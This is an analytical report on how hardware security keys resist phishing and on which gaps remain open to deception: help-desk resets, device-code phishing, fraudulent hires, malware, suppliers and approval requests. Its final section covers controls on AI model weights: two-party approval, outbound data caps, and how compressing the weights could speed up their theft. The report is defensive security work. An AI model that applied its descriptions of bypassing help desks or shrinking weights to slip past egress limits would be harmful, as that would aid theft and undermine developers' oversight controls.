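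A hurried person can easily miss the difference between a dot and a hyphen, but the browser and the device treat the two addresses as different, however good the email was. NIST's current rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025), make this the test of a good login. The chapter on login methods, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, defines phishing resistance as preventing an impostor site from obtaining usable secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. It adds that how the person got to the fake site is irrelevant.

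The real site's owner can loosen the address match. A company can let one registration work across its own subdomains, and PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes a newer option that lets a company list several web addresses that share a passkey. An attacker can't add a lookalike to that list without first taking over part of the real site.

A more theoretical weakness is that browsers rely on certificates to confirm which site they have reached. An attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real address and redirected the employee's traffic might get a usable signature, though this is far harder than sending a persuasive email. Smart cards of the kind the US government issues prevent this attack because their signature also covers the particular encrypted connection. NIST considers the smart-card method more secure but accepts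 both as phishing-resistant.

### Why codes and approvals don't work as well

Relay phishing, the technique used against the financial firms, defeats most other kinds of multi-factor authentication. When the real site requests a second factor, the fake site prompts the employee for it and forwards the response within seconds. The real site then accepts the login and issues a session token, which the attacker keeps.

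Texted codes and app codes fail because a code stays valid even if the employee types it into a fake page. It expires quickly, but an attacker can relay it to the real site in a few seconds. Push approvals, where the employee taps "yes" on a phone, fail because the prompt arrives just when the employee is trying to log in. Approving it seems natural, but doing so lets the attacker log in.

Some companies use number matching, which makes employees copy a number from the login screen into a phone app to approve a login. This helps against push bombing, in which an attacker sends prompt after prompt until the employee gives in. It doesn't stop relay phishing, because the fake page can display the same number. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks number matching and app codes above plain push approvals, and texted codes last. It classes only security keys, their built-in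 equivalents in laptops and phones, and smart cards as phishing-resistant. NIST no longer accepts push approvals that don't require copying a number or code, and it tells organisations that still use texted codes to offer an alternative and plan for a replacement.

Attackers now use relay phishing on a large scale. Between 14 and 16 April 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign aimed at more than 35,000 people in over 13,000 organisations, 92% of them in the United States. The attackers sent emails about a supposed review of the recipient's conduct at work. The emails led through several intermediate pages to a genuine Microsoft login, which the attackers relayed to capture session tokens.

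Microsoft published how many people the attackers targeted but not how many accounts they took over, so the campaign doesn't show how often relay phishing succeeds, only that criminals consider it worthwhile. Microsoft recommends security keys and similar methods for accounts that support them, and an authenticator app for accounts that still need a password. The relay used in this campaign could have passed on codes and approvals from such an app.

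### Google's claim about its own staff

The best-known evidence for security keys is a statement that Google gave to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). Since early 2017, Google had required all of its more than 85,000 employees to use security keys instead of codes from an app. A spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change.

This is impressive for a company that attackers have strong reasons to target, but it is hard to tell how much the keys helped. Google didn't say how many accounts it had lost in the years before it required keys, and many employees probably had keys by then. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, had already analysed a two-year deployment that began inside the company, and CyberScoop reported in 2016 that the deployment covered a workforce of more than 50,000.

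The statement covers about a year and a half, and only takeovers that Google knew about. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) pointed out that phishers might still have stolen something without taking over an account. The 2025 theft from Google's Salesforce system, for example, probably didn't involve taking over an employee's account.

### A study of real attacks on Google's users

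Google also worked with university researchers to compare security keys with other methods. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined accounts that attackers were known to be targeting, including many whose passwords phishers had already stolen. The researchers searched Google's records from February to May 2018 for the attackers' login attempts and, where Google had asked for further proof of identity, checked whether the attacker supplied it.

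| Further proof | Can a relay site pass it on? | Bulk phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | Yes | 10% | – |
| Texted code | Yes | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | Yes | 94% | – |
| Approval on a phone | Yes | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | No | 100% | 2 of 2 |

The researchers counted 50,867 of these demands to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers, but hardly any involved security keys. The published margin of error for keys against bulk phishing is 28 percentage points, which implies only about a dozen attempts. Attackers could plausibly fail a dozen times in a row even if their true success rate were as high as about a quarter.

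Google's public summary, *New research* (2019), states that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. The paper mentions only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Texted codes stopped 76% of targeted attempts, and a method that weak would still have about a 58% chance of stopping both attacks. It would also have about a 61% chance of stopping a dozen bulk attempts in a row. The study therefore can't show by itself that security keys are better than texted codes. We have reason to believe they are because a relay can pass on a code but not a usable signature.

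The study's figures for the other methods rest on far more attempts, but they are probably too favourable for 2026. In 2018, phishers skipped 38% of the demands for a texted code to look for an easier alternative. Criminals can now rent a relay service, so more of them can probably supply the code. Doerfler and colleagues warned that their results were a snapshot, because attackers' abilities change. They also couldn't choose which proof each attacker faced, and they studied accounts that Google already had intelligence about, not a random sample.

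Approval prompts on a phone worked better than texted codes. The researchers think this is because Google's prompt showed the device and location of whoever was trying to log in, so the user could notice a stranger. Unlike a security key, the prompt relies on the user to stay alert, so a convincing enough story could weaken its advantage.

Google estimated that about one user in a million was at risk from "hack for hire" groups, which charged around $750 to break into an account and could keep trying for more than a month. Employees with access to an unreleased model are presumably at much greater risk, so the column for targeted attacks is more relevant to them.

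### Three stolen passwords at Cloudflare

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within a minute, some on their personal phones. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare's system for spotting new addresses that used its name missed this one because it was too recent to appear in the listings.

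Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page, which passed them on at once. The page was also set up to request an app code, but Cloudflare didn't use such codes and had allowed only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. Its logs recorded the attacker trying to log in with the correct passwords and failing each time at the security key step.

Cloudflare employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and security staff blocked the site on company devices a few minutes later. The hosting provider took the site down after 36 minutes, and Cloudflare reset the last of the stolen passwords 11 minutes after that. If employees had logged in with one-time codes instead of security keys, even this response might have been too slow, because an attacker can relay a code and complete the login within seconds of the employee typing it.

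Cloudflare's account is stronger evidence than Google's statement in one respect, because Cloudflare documented that employees were deceived and that the attackers still could not log in. The absence of takeovers at Google could partly mean that few employees were deceived. However, Cloudflare's account covers one attack with three stolen passwords, and the company used the same post to promote its security products.

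As a rough comparison, the communications company Twilio disclosed a breach after a very similar attack at around the same time, and evidence from the attacker's server suggested that the same attacker was behind both. Cloudflare wrote that such an attack would probably have breached most organisations. The two companies may have differed in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the difference in outcome was due to the keys.

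After the login, the fake page would also have downloaded a program for controlling the employee's computer remotely. None of the three employees got that far, and Cloudflare says its other software would have blocked the installation.

### Hardware keys and passkeys that sync

A passkey is a WebAuthn login that can be stored on a phone or laptop instead of a separate device. Many passkeys are synchronised, meaning a cloud service copies the private key to all of the user's devices. Synchronised passkeys are as effective as hardware keys against a fake login page, because both require the site's address to match the one registered.

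Hardware keys and synchronised passkeys differ in how an attacker might get the private key. A hardware key creates it inside the device and has no function for exporting it. A synchronised passkey is stored in several places, and NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* lists the additional risks: the user may share it, an intruder may break into the cloud service, or someone may get in through the cloud account's recovery process. If an employee keeps a work passkey in a personal cloud account, the security of the work login may depend on a recovery process that the employer doesn't run.

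Companies can reduce these risks by managing their employees' devices and restricting where passkeys can be copied. They can also refuse synchronised passkeys. During registration, the browser sends the site data showing whether the private key can be copied, and many devices can supply a signed statement of their make and model. A developer can therefore accept only the hardware it has issued.

### Available everywhere, or required everywhere

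A company that offers its staff security keys may still be vulnerable to relay phishing if their accounts also accept texted codes, because an attacker can use the relay to ask for a code instead. Google's 2019 statement covered only people who used security keys exclusively.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* makes the same distinction. At the middle of three levels, a service must offer a phishing-resistant login, but most users don't have to use it. US federal agencies must require it of their own staff and contractors. At the highest level, everyone must use it, with a private key that can't be exported, so synchronised passkeys don't qualify. Sessions at that level also end after at most 12 hours, which limits how long a stolen session token is useful. A company that says it supports security keys could be at either level, and at the middle level an attacker may still be able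 to phish employees who use a weaker login.

Requiring keys everywhere is harder than buying them. CISA notes that some older systems don't support keys and that large organisations may struggle to switch everyone at once. It suggests that help-desk staff and system administrators could switch first. Cloudflare had to put its older applications behind a common login that required a key. An attacker who obtains a password will look for any system that doesn't require a key.

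People also forget or lose their keys. In Doerfler and colleagues' data on ordinary users, 67% of requests for a security key ended in a successful login, compared with 82% for texted codes. Almost everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so nearly all the failures came from people who skipped the request or gave up, perhaps because they had left the key at home. A company has to give these people another way to log in. A second registered key keeps the protection intact, but a texted code makes phishing possible again.

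### What better persuasion is worth against a key

Better phishing emails help attackers against companies that use codes. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, tailoring raised the click rate from 12% to 54%. Suppose an attacker writes to 100 employees, a quarter of those who click enter a password, and texted codes stop 76% of the resulting login attempts, as in the Google study. The ordinary email yields 3 passwords and probably no more than one login. The tailored email yields 13 or 14 passwords and about three logins. The quarter is an assumption, but the tailored email yields 4.5 times as many logins as long as the share is the same for both emails.

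If every system requires a security key, neither email produces a login. The better email still collects more passwords, and some may work on outside services where employees reused them. But each time the attacker tries one at the company, the login system records a correct password without a valid key, which is a clear sign of phishing, so a more persuasive campaign would give the company more warnings.

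AI could make a larger difference where companies still rely on codes. In 2018, targeted attackers got past texted codes in 24% of attempts, compared with 4% for bulk phishers. Doerfler and colleagues attribute the gap to targeted attackers having better tools and spending more time on each victim. Language models reduce the time an attacker must spend on each victim, so bulk phishing might come to succeed about as often as targeted attacks did.

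A caller who uses a cloned voice to sound exactly like the chief executive can persuade an employee to touch a security key, but can't make the key sign for the wrong address. NIST's rules also forbid using voice recognition to confirm identity at login, so a clone can't stand in for the employee under those rules. An attacker who knows that a developer's staff use security keys would do better to ask them to do something a key doesn't protect against, such as running a file or registering a new device, than to ask for their passwords.

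## How can deception still succeed when staff use hardware keys?

A hardware security key proves that someone holding it is logging in to the genuine site, but not that the right person has the key, that their laptop is free of malicious software, or that the request they are about to carry out is legitimate. An attacker who can't get past the keys can target the help desk that replaces them, an older login method that is still enabled, or a supplier with its own passwords. A strict developer can close some of these gaps almost completely by changing a setting, but others will stay partly open as long as people do the work. The seven gaps below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to close.

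### Weaker logins left switched on

An attacker can bypass a hardware key if the account also accepts texted codes or app approvals in its place. Scattered Spider, a criminal group that specialises in deceiving people by phone, has attacked these weaker methods. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory that agencies in four countries last updated in July 2025, describes how members persuaded mobile carriers to move employees' phone numbers to SIM cards the group controlled, so that the group received the codes. The group also used push bombing, which means sending someone repeated approval requests in the hope that they accept one. In August 2025, Proofpoint researchers demonstrated that a relay phishing site could get a Microsoft login to offer a weaker method to someone with a registered key, though they hadn't seen criminals do this.

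The solution is to remove every other login method from the account, give each employee a second key, and retire any older system that can't be put behind a login requiring a key. After that, a login with a texted code or a new phone number on an account that shouldn't have one is a clear warning sign. This is the easiest gap to close because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and the company can check its work by listing the methods each account accepts.

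### Approving somebody else's device

Typing a password on a television is awkward, so many services have the television show a short code instead. The user enters the code on the service's genuine login page, using a phone or laptop, and this logs the television in. Companies use the same procedure for printers and meeting-room screens.

In device-code phishing, attackers generate a code on their own system and persuade the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page, which then issues tokens to the attacker, according to IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator. A security key doesn't stop this because the employee is on the genuine site, so the key correctly signs for that address while the employee unknowingly approves the attacker's access.

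State hackers used device-code phishing before criminals sold it as a service. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks on governments, charities and companies since August 2024. Microsoft later linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russian intelligence. In February 2026, criminals launched EvilTokens, which offered device-code phishing for $1,500 plus $500 a month. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had linked the service to more than 12,000 hijacked inboxes at over 10,000 organisations by the time Microsoft took it offline that September. Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) reports signs that some attackers had switched to the technique from relay phishing. Okta sells a competing login service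 and has a reason to stress Microsoft's problems, but Microsoft's own figures also show a serious problem.

The takedown didn't end these attacks. In November 2026, Huntress found 468 devices that attackers had registered to 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* (2026). A registered device receives its own token. That token keeps working after a password reset (Woollacott, *Microsoft 365 device-code phishing campaign hits hundreds of organizations*, 2026), so the company has to find and delete the device.

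The attackers hijacked barely more than one account per organisation, so they evidently spread their attempts across a great many companies. The number of people who received the messages is unclear, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a determined attempt on one developer would work.

A company can block device code logins for everyone except a short list of devices that need them. Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* warns that introducing security keys doesn't do this automatically. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* reports that about a quarter of the customers who had paid for the necessary Microsoft feature hadn't set it up. The block can also interfere with registering legitimate devices, so it needs some planning. Companies also need a rule that only administrators can approve new applications that ask for access to company data. That would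 have prevented thefts like the one from Google's Salesforce system, where callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious program.

The signs in the logs are a device-code login by someone who has never used one, or a new device that the company didn't issue. Unfamiliar internet addresses are a weaker sign, because the attackers in November connected mostly through home broadband and used no address for more than two victims. Microsoft's Defender software raised an alert for 25 of the 47 victims whose organisations had connected it to Huntress. A simpler rule for staff is to enter a code only if it appears on a device in front of them that they are trying to log in.

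### Lost keys and the help desk

A help-desk worker who mistakes a stranger for an employee may register the stranger's own key, which will then work for logging in as that employee. The FBI says Scattered Spider prepares for this kind of impersonation, often over several calls. The group first learns what a help desk asks for before resetting a login. It then gathers the answers from social media, leaked databases and further calls to staff, and finally phones as the employee to request the reset. Personal facts are poor proof of identity because the attacker has usually collected them before requesting the reset.

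The best-known case is the September 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The malware archive vx-underground reported that the attackers had found an employee on LinkedIn and needed only a ten-minute call to the help desk. That detail didn't come from MGM. The company told investors that the attack would cost it about $100 million.

The cleaning-products company Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that in August 2023, help-desk workers at its contractor Cognizant gave a caller new passwords and reset the account's second authentication factor without checking who was calling. Cognizant disputes that it was responsible for the breach. If Clorox's allegation is true, the attacker didn't need a convincing impersonation.

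The joint advisory recommends security keys and staff training, but its list of defences includes no procedure for verifying a caller who asks for a reset. It does link to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies to review how their help desks identify staff, especially those with powerful accounts.

A developer can also make it harder for an impostor to get a replacement key. Employees with two keys can use the second to replace the first without help. Someone who has lost both can collect a new one in person from a colleague who compares their face with the company's records. For a remote employee, the help desk can call the employee's manager at a number on file, and the manager can verify the employee before a second person approves the reset. The company can also notify the employee through every channel it has and wait a day before the new key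 gives access to anything sensitive.

An attempt often leaves signs before it succeeds, such as callers asking how resets work or several calls about the same employee. If it succeeds, the logs show a reset, a new key and a login from an unfamiliar device in quick succession. The real employee may also report being notified of a reset they didn't request.

These checks can close the gap almost completely, but only if the help desk follows them every time, even when an impatient executive wants access quickly. This makes the gap harder to close than the previous two.

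### A new colleague under a false name

A company gives hardware keys to everyone it hires, so someone who gets a job there under a false identity can log in without having to bypass the key.

KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a real American's identity and a stock photo altered with AI, and passed four video interviews and a background check. When the company laptop arrived, the new employee began loading malware onto it. KnowBe4's security staff isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts, and the company says it lost no data.

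This kind of scheme isn't rare. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona resident to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, partly by hosting their work laptops at home. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Most such workers seem to want the salary, but an AI developer's code would be worth much more, and the FBI warned in January 2025 that some workers had copied their employers' code and demanded a ransom.

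AI has made this gap much worse. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job, although some couldn't write basic code or professional English on their own. Previously, only a competent programmer could get and keep a programming job under a false name. A live deepfake could also help an applicant match a stolen identity, but the KnowBe4 applicant apparently succeeded with an altered photo and their own face.

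Meeting every new employee in person to check their documents and hand over their laptop and key would stop most of these schemes, and would cost very little compared with an engineer's salary. Contractors are the likely exception, because an outside agency often interviews them. A meeting also doesn't stop somebody who applies under their real name and secretly works for someone else. New staff should therefore start with narrow access, as they did at KnowBe4.

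Colleagues may notice that an employee doesn't resemble the person they interviewed, or never turns on a camera. Other signs include a request to send the work laptop to an unexpected address, remote-control software on the laptop, and logins from somewhere the employee doesn't live.

### Malicious programs on an employee's computer

A security key protects the login but not the session token created afterward, which malware on the employee's computer can copy. In December 2022, malware stole a session token from the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests other companies' software. The engineer had already logged in with two-factor authentication, and the company's antivirus software missed the malware. The thief then used the engineer's access to copy customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI began investigating a week later, after a customer reported suspicious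 activity.

An attacker can use deception to get the program onto the laptop. The FBI reports that Scattered Spider posed as help-desk staff and told employees to run commercial remote-access software. Such software has legitimate uses, so antivirus programs may ignore it. The group also used programs that collect passwords and session tokens from browsers. The hackers who deceived the maintainer of Axios disguised their program as a missing component for a video call.

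The advisory mainly recommends allowing only approved programs to run. This works well for a recruiter, who needs a browser and a few office applications. But researchers download and run unfamiliar code all day, so a developer that strictly enforced the rule on their laptops would stop much of its own work. A better arrangement is to run unfamiliar code on a separate machine whose logins give no access to anything valuable.

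Companies can also tie a session token to a private key inside the laptop, so that a copied token won't work on another device. But malware that stays on the laptop can still act through the employee's session. Requiring another touch of the security key for sensitive actions limits what the malware can do, although the employee might touch the key if a plausible prompt appears at the right moment.

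The logs may show the same session in use from two places, or an unapproved remote-access program. If the intruder works entirely through the employee's laptop, the intrusion is harder to detect, and the company has to notice the employee's account opening files it doesn't usually open.

### Suppliers and connected tools

Cloudflare's security keys protected it from phishing in 2022, but they couldn't prevent a breach through one of its suppliers, the software company Salesloft, in August 2025. Hackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of Salesloft's customers. Salesloft's chat tool, Drift, had permission to read that data, so the hackers didn't need to deceive anyone at Cloudflare or log in as one of its employees. They copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text and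 had to replace them.

A developer relies on its suppliers to protect whatever it entrusts to them. The FBI reports that Scattered Spider has broken into outside services that had access to several target companies and abused the trust between companies and their contracted help desks.

The developer can require suppliers' staff to use its login system and hardware keys when they work on its systems. It can give connected tools narrow permissions that expire, and keep passwords and tokens out of support tickets. These steps reduce the damage from a breach at a supplier, but they don't make a breach less likely. Some suppliers, such as the cloud companies that run the developer's computers, need access that the developer can't easily reduce.

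Warnings tend to come late. A connected tool that suddenly reads far more data than usual, or connects from a new address, should raise an alarm. But if the data is on the supplier's systems, the developer has no logs to watch. In the Mixpanel theft, OpenAI received a copy of the stolen data 17 days after Mixpanel detected the phishing.

### Asking someone who is allowed to do it

A company trusts its employees to use their permissions for proper reasons. An attacker doesn't need a login if they can deceive an employee into using those permissions for them, as happened at Arup.

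Criminals attempt this constantly, usually for money. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million fraudulent business emails in the first quarter of 2026, most of them generic messages that took little effort. One automated campaign in the next quarter reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and few of the messages would interest an engineer at an AI developer.

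EvilTokens came closer to providing what such an attack would need. Its AI tools read a hijacked inbox and worked out who approved payments, who trusted whom and which person to impersonate. Greig reports that the service did most of this work within minutes, whereas criminals used to spend days or weeks on it. An attacker could use similar analysis to find out who approves access to a code repository.

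After breaking into a company, members of Scattered Spider contacted other employees through its messaging tools to gain more access. They also searched messages for signs that anyone had noticed them and joined the calls where staff discussed the response to the breach. The separate channel for checking a request therefore has to be outside the company's chat and email.

For the most dangerous actions, the developer can require two-party authorisation, in which the approver starts a new conversation with the requester instead of replying to the request. It can't do this for every action, because an engineer may approve dozens of small changes in a week, and a second person who has to check them all will soon stop reading them carefully. Approval systems also can't control what a researcher explains in conversation to someone posing as a colleague.

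Logs are least useful in these cases because they record an ordinary employee doing something permitted. The oddities are in the context, such as a first request of its kind, an instruction not to tell the team, or a reason to skip the usual form. The employee is often the only person who can notice them.

### Where AI makes a difference

AI makes most of these gaps worse, but it helps least where a setting can remove the attacker's opportunity altogether.

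| Weak point | How far a strict developer can close it | What AI adds for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker login methods | Completely, once every system accepts keys | Very little |
| Device and application approval | Almost completely | Volume and individually written messages |
| Account recovery | Almost completely, if staff never skip the checks | Cheap preparatory calls, cloned voices |
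| False-identity hiring | Mostly, by meeting people in person | Help with interviews and with the job |
| Malicious programs | Partly, because researchers run new code | Long, fluent correspondence |
| Suppliers | Partly, because suppliers run their own defences | Cheap attempts on many small suppliers |
| Requests to authorised staff | Partly, by protecting a short list of actions | Cloned voices and better choice of targets |

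The ranking mostly follows how much each defence depends on people. Once a company has blocked device-code logins, employees can't be tricked by email into approving one. A help-desk procedure is nearly as good, but staff have to follow it even when they are busy. The defences at the bottom of the table depend on other companies or on an employee's judgement about a single request. The order is itself a judgement and would vary by company. For example, a developer whose staff all work remotely would find false-identity hiring much harder to prevent.

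Volume is the best-documented effect of AI. In one wave of device-code phishing, Huntress found no two identical messages across 344 victim organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing*. Filters that look for repeated text would miss such messages. But even automated attacks give defenders some warning. In a campaign Microsoft reported in April 2026, the attackers checked which accounts existed and sent the phishing messages 10 to 15 days later, according to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover*.

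A cloned voice usually adds little to a call to the help desk, because the worker who answers rarely knows what the employee sounds like. It would be more useful for imitating the manager who is supposed to verify that employee, so the help desk should call the manager rather than accept a call from them. An automated caller like ViKing could also make the preparatory calls, since asking how resets work is easier than persuading someone to grant one.

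Fluent correspondence over several weeks probably helps attackers most when they send malicious files, since people open files from contacts they have come to trust. The public cases don't show how much AI improves this tactic.

### Do exceptions make the keys pointless?

Hardware keys make a company less vulnerable even if attackers can still target a help desk whose staff can make exceptions, because a help desk is harder to attack than a login page. A login page is available to everyone at all hours and takes seconds to use. An attacker with a good fake page can try every employee on the same morning and needs only one of them to make a mistake.

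Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees who each log in once per working day, and one in 20 loses both keys in a year. The company would handle about 500,000 logins and 100 account recoveries a year, or roughly two recoveries a week. It can't have two people examine every login, but two people can easily spend an hour on each recovery. If an attacker tries to impersonate 20 employees in one week, the help desk will get 22 recovery requests instead of the usual two, and someone should notice.

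Each attempt also has to deceive more people. The help-desk worker must believe the caller, the second person must approve the reset after a separate check, and the real employee must miss the notices for a day. These steps aren't independent, because a good story may convince both workers. But if the second person contacts the employee directly, the caller's story hardly matters. AI can make it very easy to call again, but a failed call can still alert the company.

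Deception can still succeed at companies where account recovery is quick. If a contractor's help desk worker will reset an account after one short call, an attacker can bypass the hardware key by phoning and impersonating an employee. Exceptions also tend to multiply, as executives ask for faster service and temporary arrangements for one project become permanent. An AI developer can gauge its exposure by counting last year's resets, checking how long each took, and having its own security staff phone the help desk to request one.

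## What stands between one employee's account and the model weights?

At a developer with strict controls, an attacker who takes over one ordinary employee's session still has to reach an account that can open the model weights, get a second person to approve the request, and move terabytes of data past a limit on outgoing traffic. An attacker has much less left to do from a research engineer's account than from a recruiter's. Developers describe these controls in some detail, but outsiders have checked few of them individually.

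### Starting from a recruiter's laptop

If an attacker has a program running on a recruiter's laptop and can act through the recruiter's logins, that access helps with planning, but the recruiter's account doesn't have permission to open the weights. The most detailed public description of the controls the attacker would face next is a list of ten that Anthropic published in February 2026, in a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

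An attacker who controls a recruiter's account first has to find somebody with access to the model weights. If only a few people have it, the attacker must deceive one of them rather than whoever is easiest to fool. Each message from the account also gives a colleague a reason to ask the recruiter about it.

A session token stolen from an employee with access to the weights may not work on the attacker's own computer. Anthropic says that only devices it manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and that sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. The attacker therefore has to keep working through the employee's laptop, where the company's security software is running. A developer can also give staff a separate account and machine for sensitive work, with no email or web browsing, so that an attacker who got in by email would not control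 the machine used for that work.

Anthropic also allows only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices, so an attacker may have to use the programs already there. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) claims only that this control, together with detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

Two-party authorisation is harder to get around. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically, and accounts with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour. An attacker who had compromised the employee's laptop would need the employee to touch the key at the right moment and a colleague to believe the justification. A language model could write a plausible justification from the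 employee's own messages, so the protection depends heavily on whether the approver talks to the requester before approving.

An attacker might change a program that already runs alongside the weights instead of making a request. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, and extra review of some changes. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files.

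The company collects security logs centrally and looks for unusual activity. It also sets traps, such as decoy systems that no employee has a reason to use. These are especially likely to catch an intruder who doesn't know the network and has to explore it.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold its weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time it takes to send depends on the cap:

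- At 100 megabits per second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

These rates are illustrative, since developers don't publish their real caps. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so a full copy would take several times as long.

The delay gives security staff time to notice the transfer and stop it. If they do so within an hour, the thief has 45 gigabytes (4.5% of the file) at the faster rate and less than half a gigabyte at the slower rate.

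A cap on outgoing data also limits theft no matter how convincing the deception was. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account can change a software setting, but would find a physical limit much harder to remove.

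Compression weakens this defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. If the thief compressed them to a tenth of their size, the 93 days would fall to about nine, and the 22 hours to just over two. Compressing the file takes computing power inside the developer's systems, and defenders could notice that too. The paper recommends tight upload limits, weights that are harder to compress, and watermarks that would help identify a stolen copy.

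Legitimate traffic makes a cap on outbound data less effective for a popular model. Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens of text a day, at about four bytes each, or 4 terabytes in total. A cap loose enough to let all of it through would also let a one-terabyte file out in about six hours. A thief who used the whole allowance would cut off customers and be noticed quickly, but one who used a tenth of it would need only two and a half days. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that such a cap works only if models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A new model that a few hundred employees are testing is therefore easier to protect this way than one with millions of users.

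A developer can tighten the cap without cutting off users. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the model's answers allows a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in, and checking that the model would really have produced it.

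Network caps don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, though an attacker who works only by email and phone would need an accomplice for that. They also don't protect know-how, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that an outsider can pick up some of it just by seeing a screen.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave developers and their critics a common scale. Its five security levels match its five levels of attacker, and each describes a system that would probably stop attackers up to that level:

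| Security level | Strongest attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a RAND report, says the report identifies 38 methods of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains that RAND sorts the methods into nine categories. Deceiving staff to get their logins belongs under compromising existing credentials, while bribery and extortion belong under human intelligence.

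Protection against phishing is only a small part of any security level. A developer could give everyone a hardware key and still be at a low level if its suppliers, data centres or server software were weak. A developer at a high level should withstand the takeover of an employee's account, because its other controls don't depend on that account.

Nevo, who led the RAND report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach the top security level, which suggests that developers can't be expected to reach it alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the policy Anthropic announced in February 2026, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

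Anthropic's target is closest to level 3. The company aims to protect its weights against most non-state attackers, including crime groups and corporate spies, and against unsophisticated insiders. It does not aim to stop states that target it specifically or what it calls sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it said that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

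*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic is probably breaking its promise to protect against corporate espionage, because it keeps its weights on machines that belong to large cloud companies. The argument is based on what the policy promises and who can reach the hardware, not on tests of Anthropic's controls. No developer appears to have published an independent finding that it meets a particular RAND security level.

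### What developers say, and what outsiders have checked

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers some of the same controls as Anthropic's list but in much less detail. It says the company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them, and uses multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also limits the rate of access to the weights and restricts outgoing connections from the environments where models run.

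| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for staff | Stated | Not stated |
| Second person approves access to weights | Stated | Stated |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Stated | Not stated |
| Limits on outgoing data | Stated | Stated |
| General security management | Independently audited | Independently audited |
| Design of the weight controls | Outside audit of an early version | Not stated |

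Both companies have passed SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and both hold ISO 27001 certificates for managing information security. These are real checks of ordinary business security, but a reader can't tell from them how low the cap on outgoing data is or whether an approver has ever refused a request. Anthropic says outside audits of its early weight-security design led to important improvements, but it hasn't published the findings. Both companies also hire people to test their systems by attacking them.

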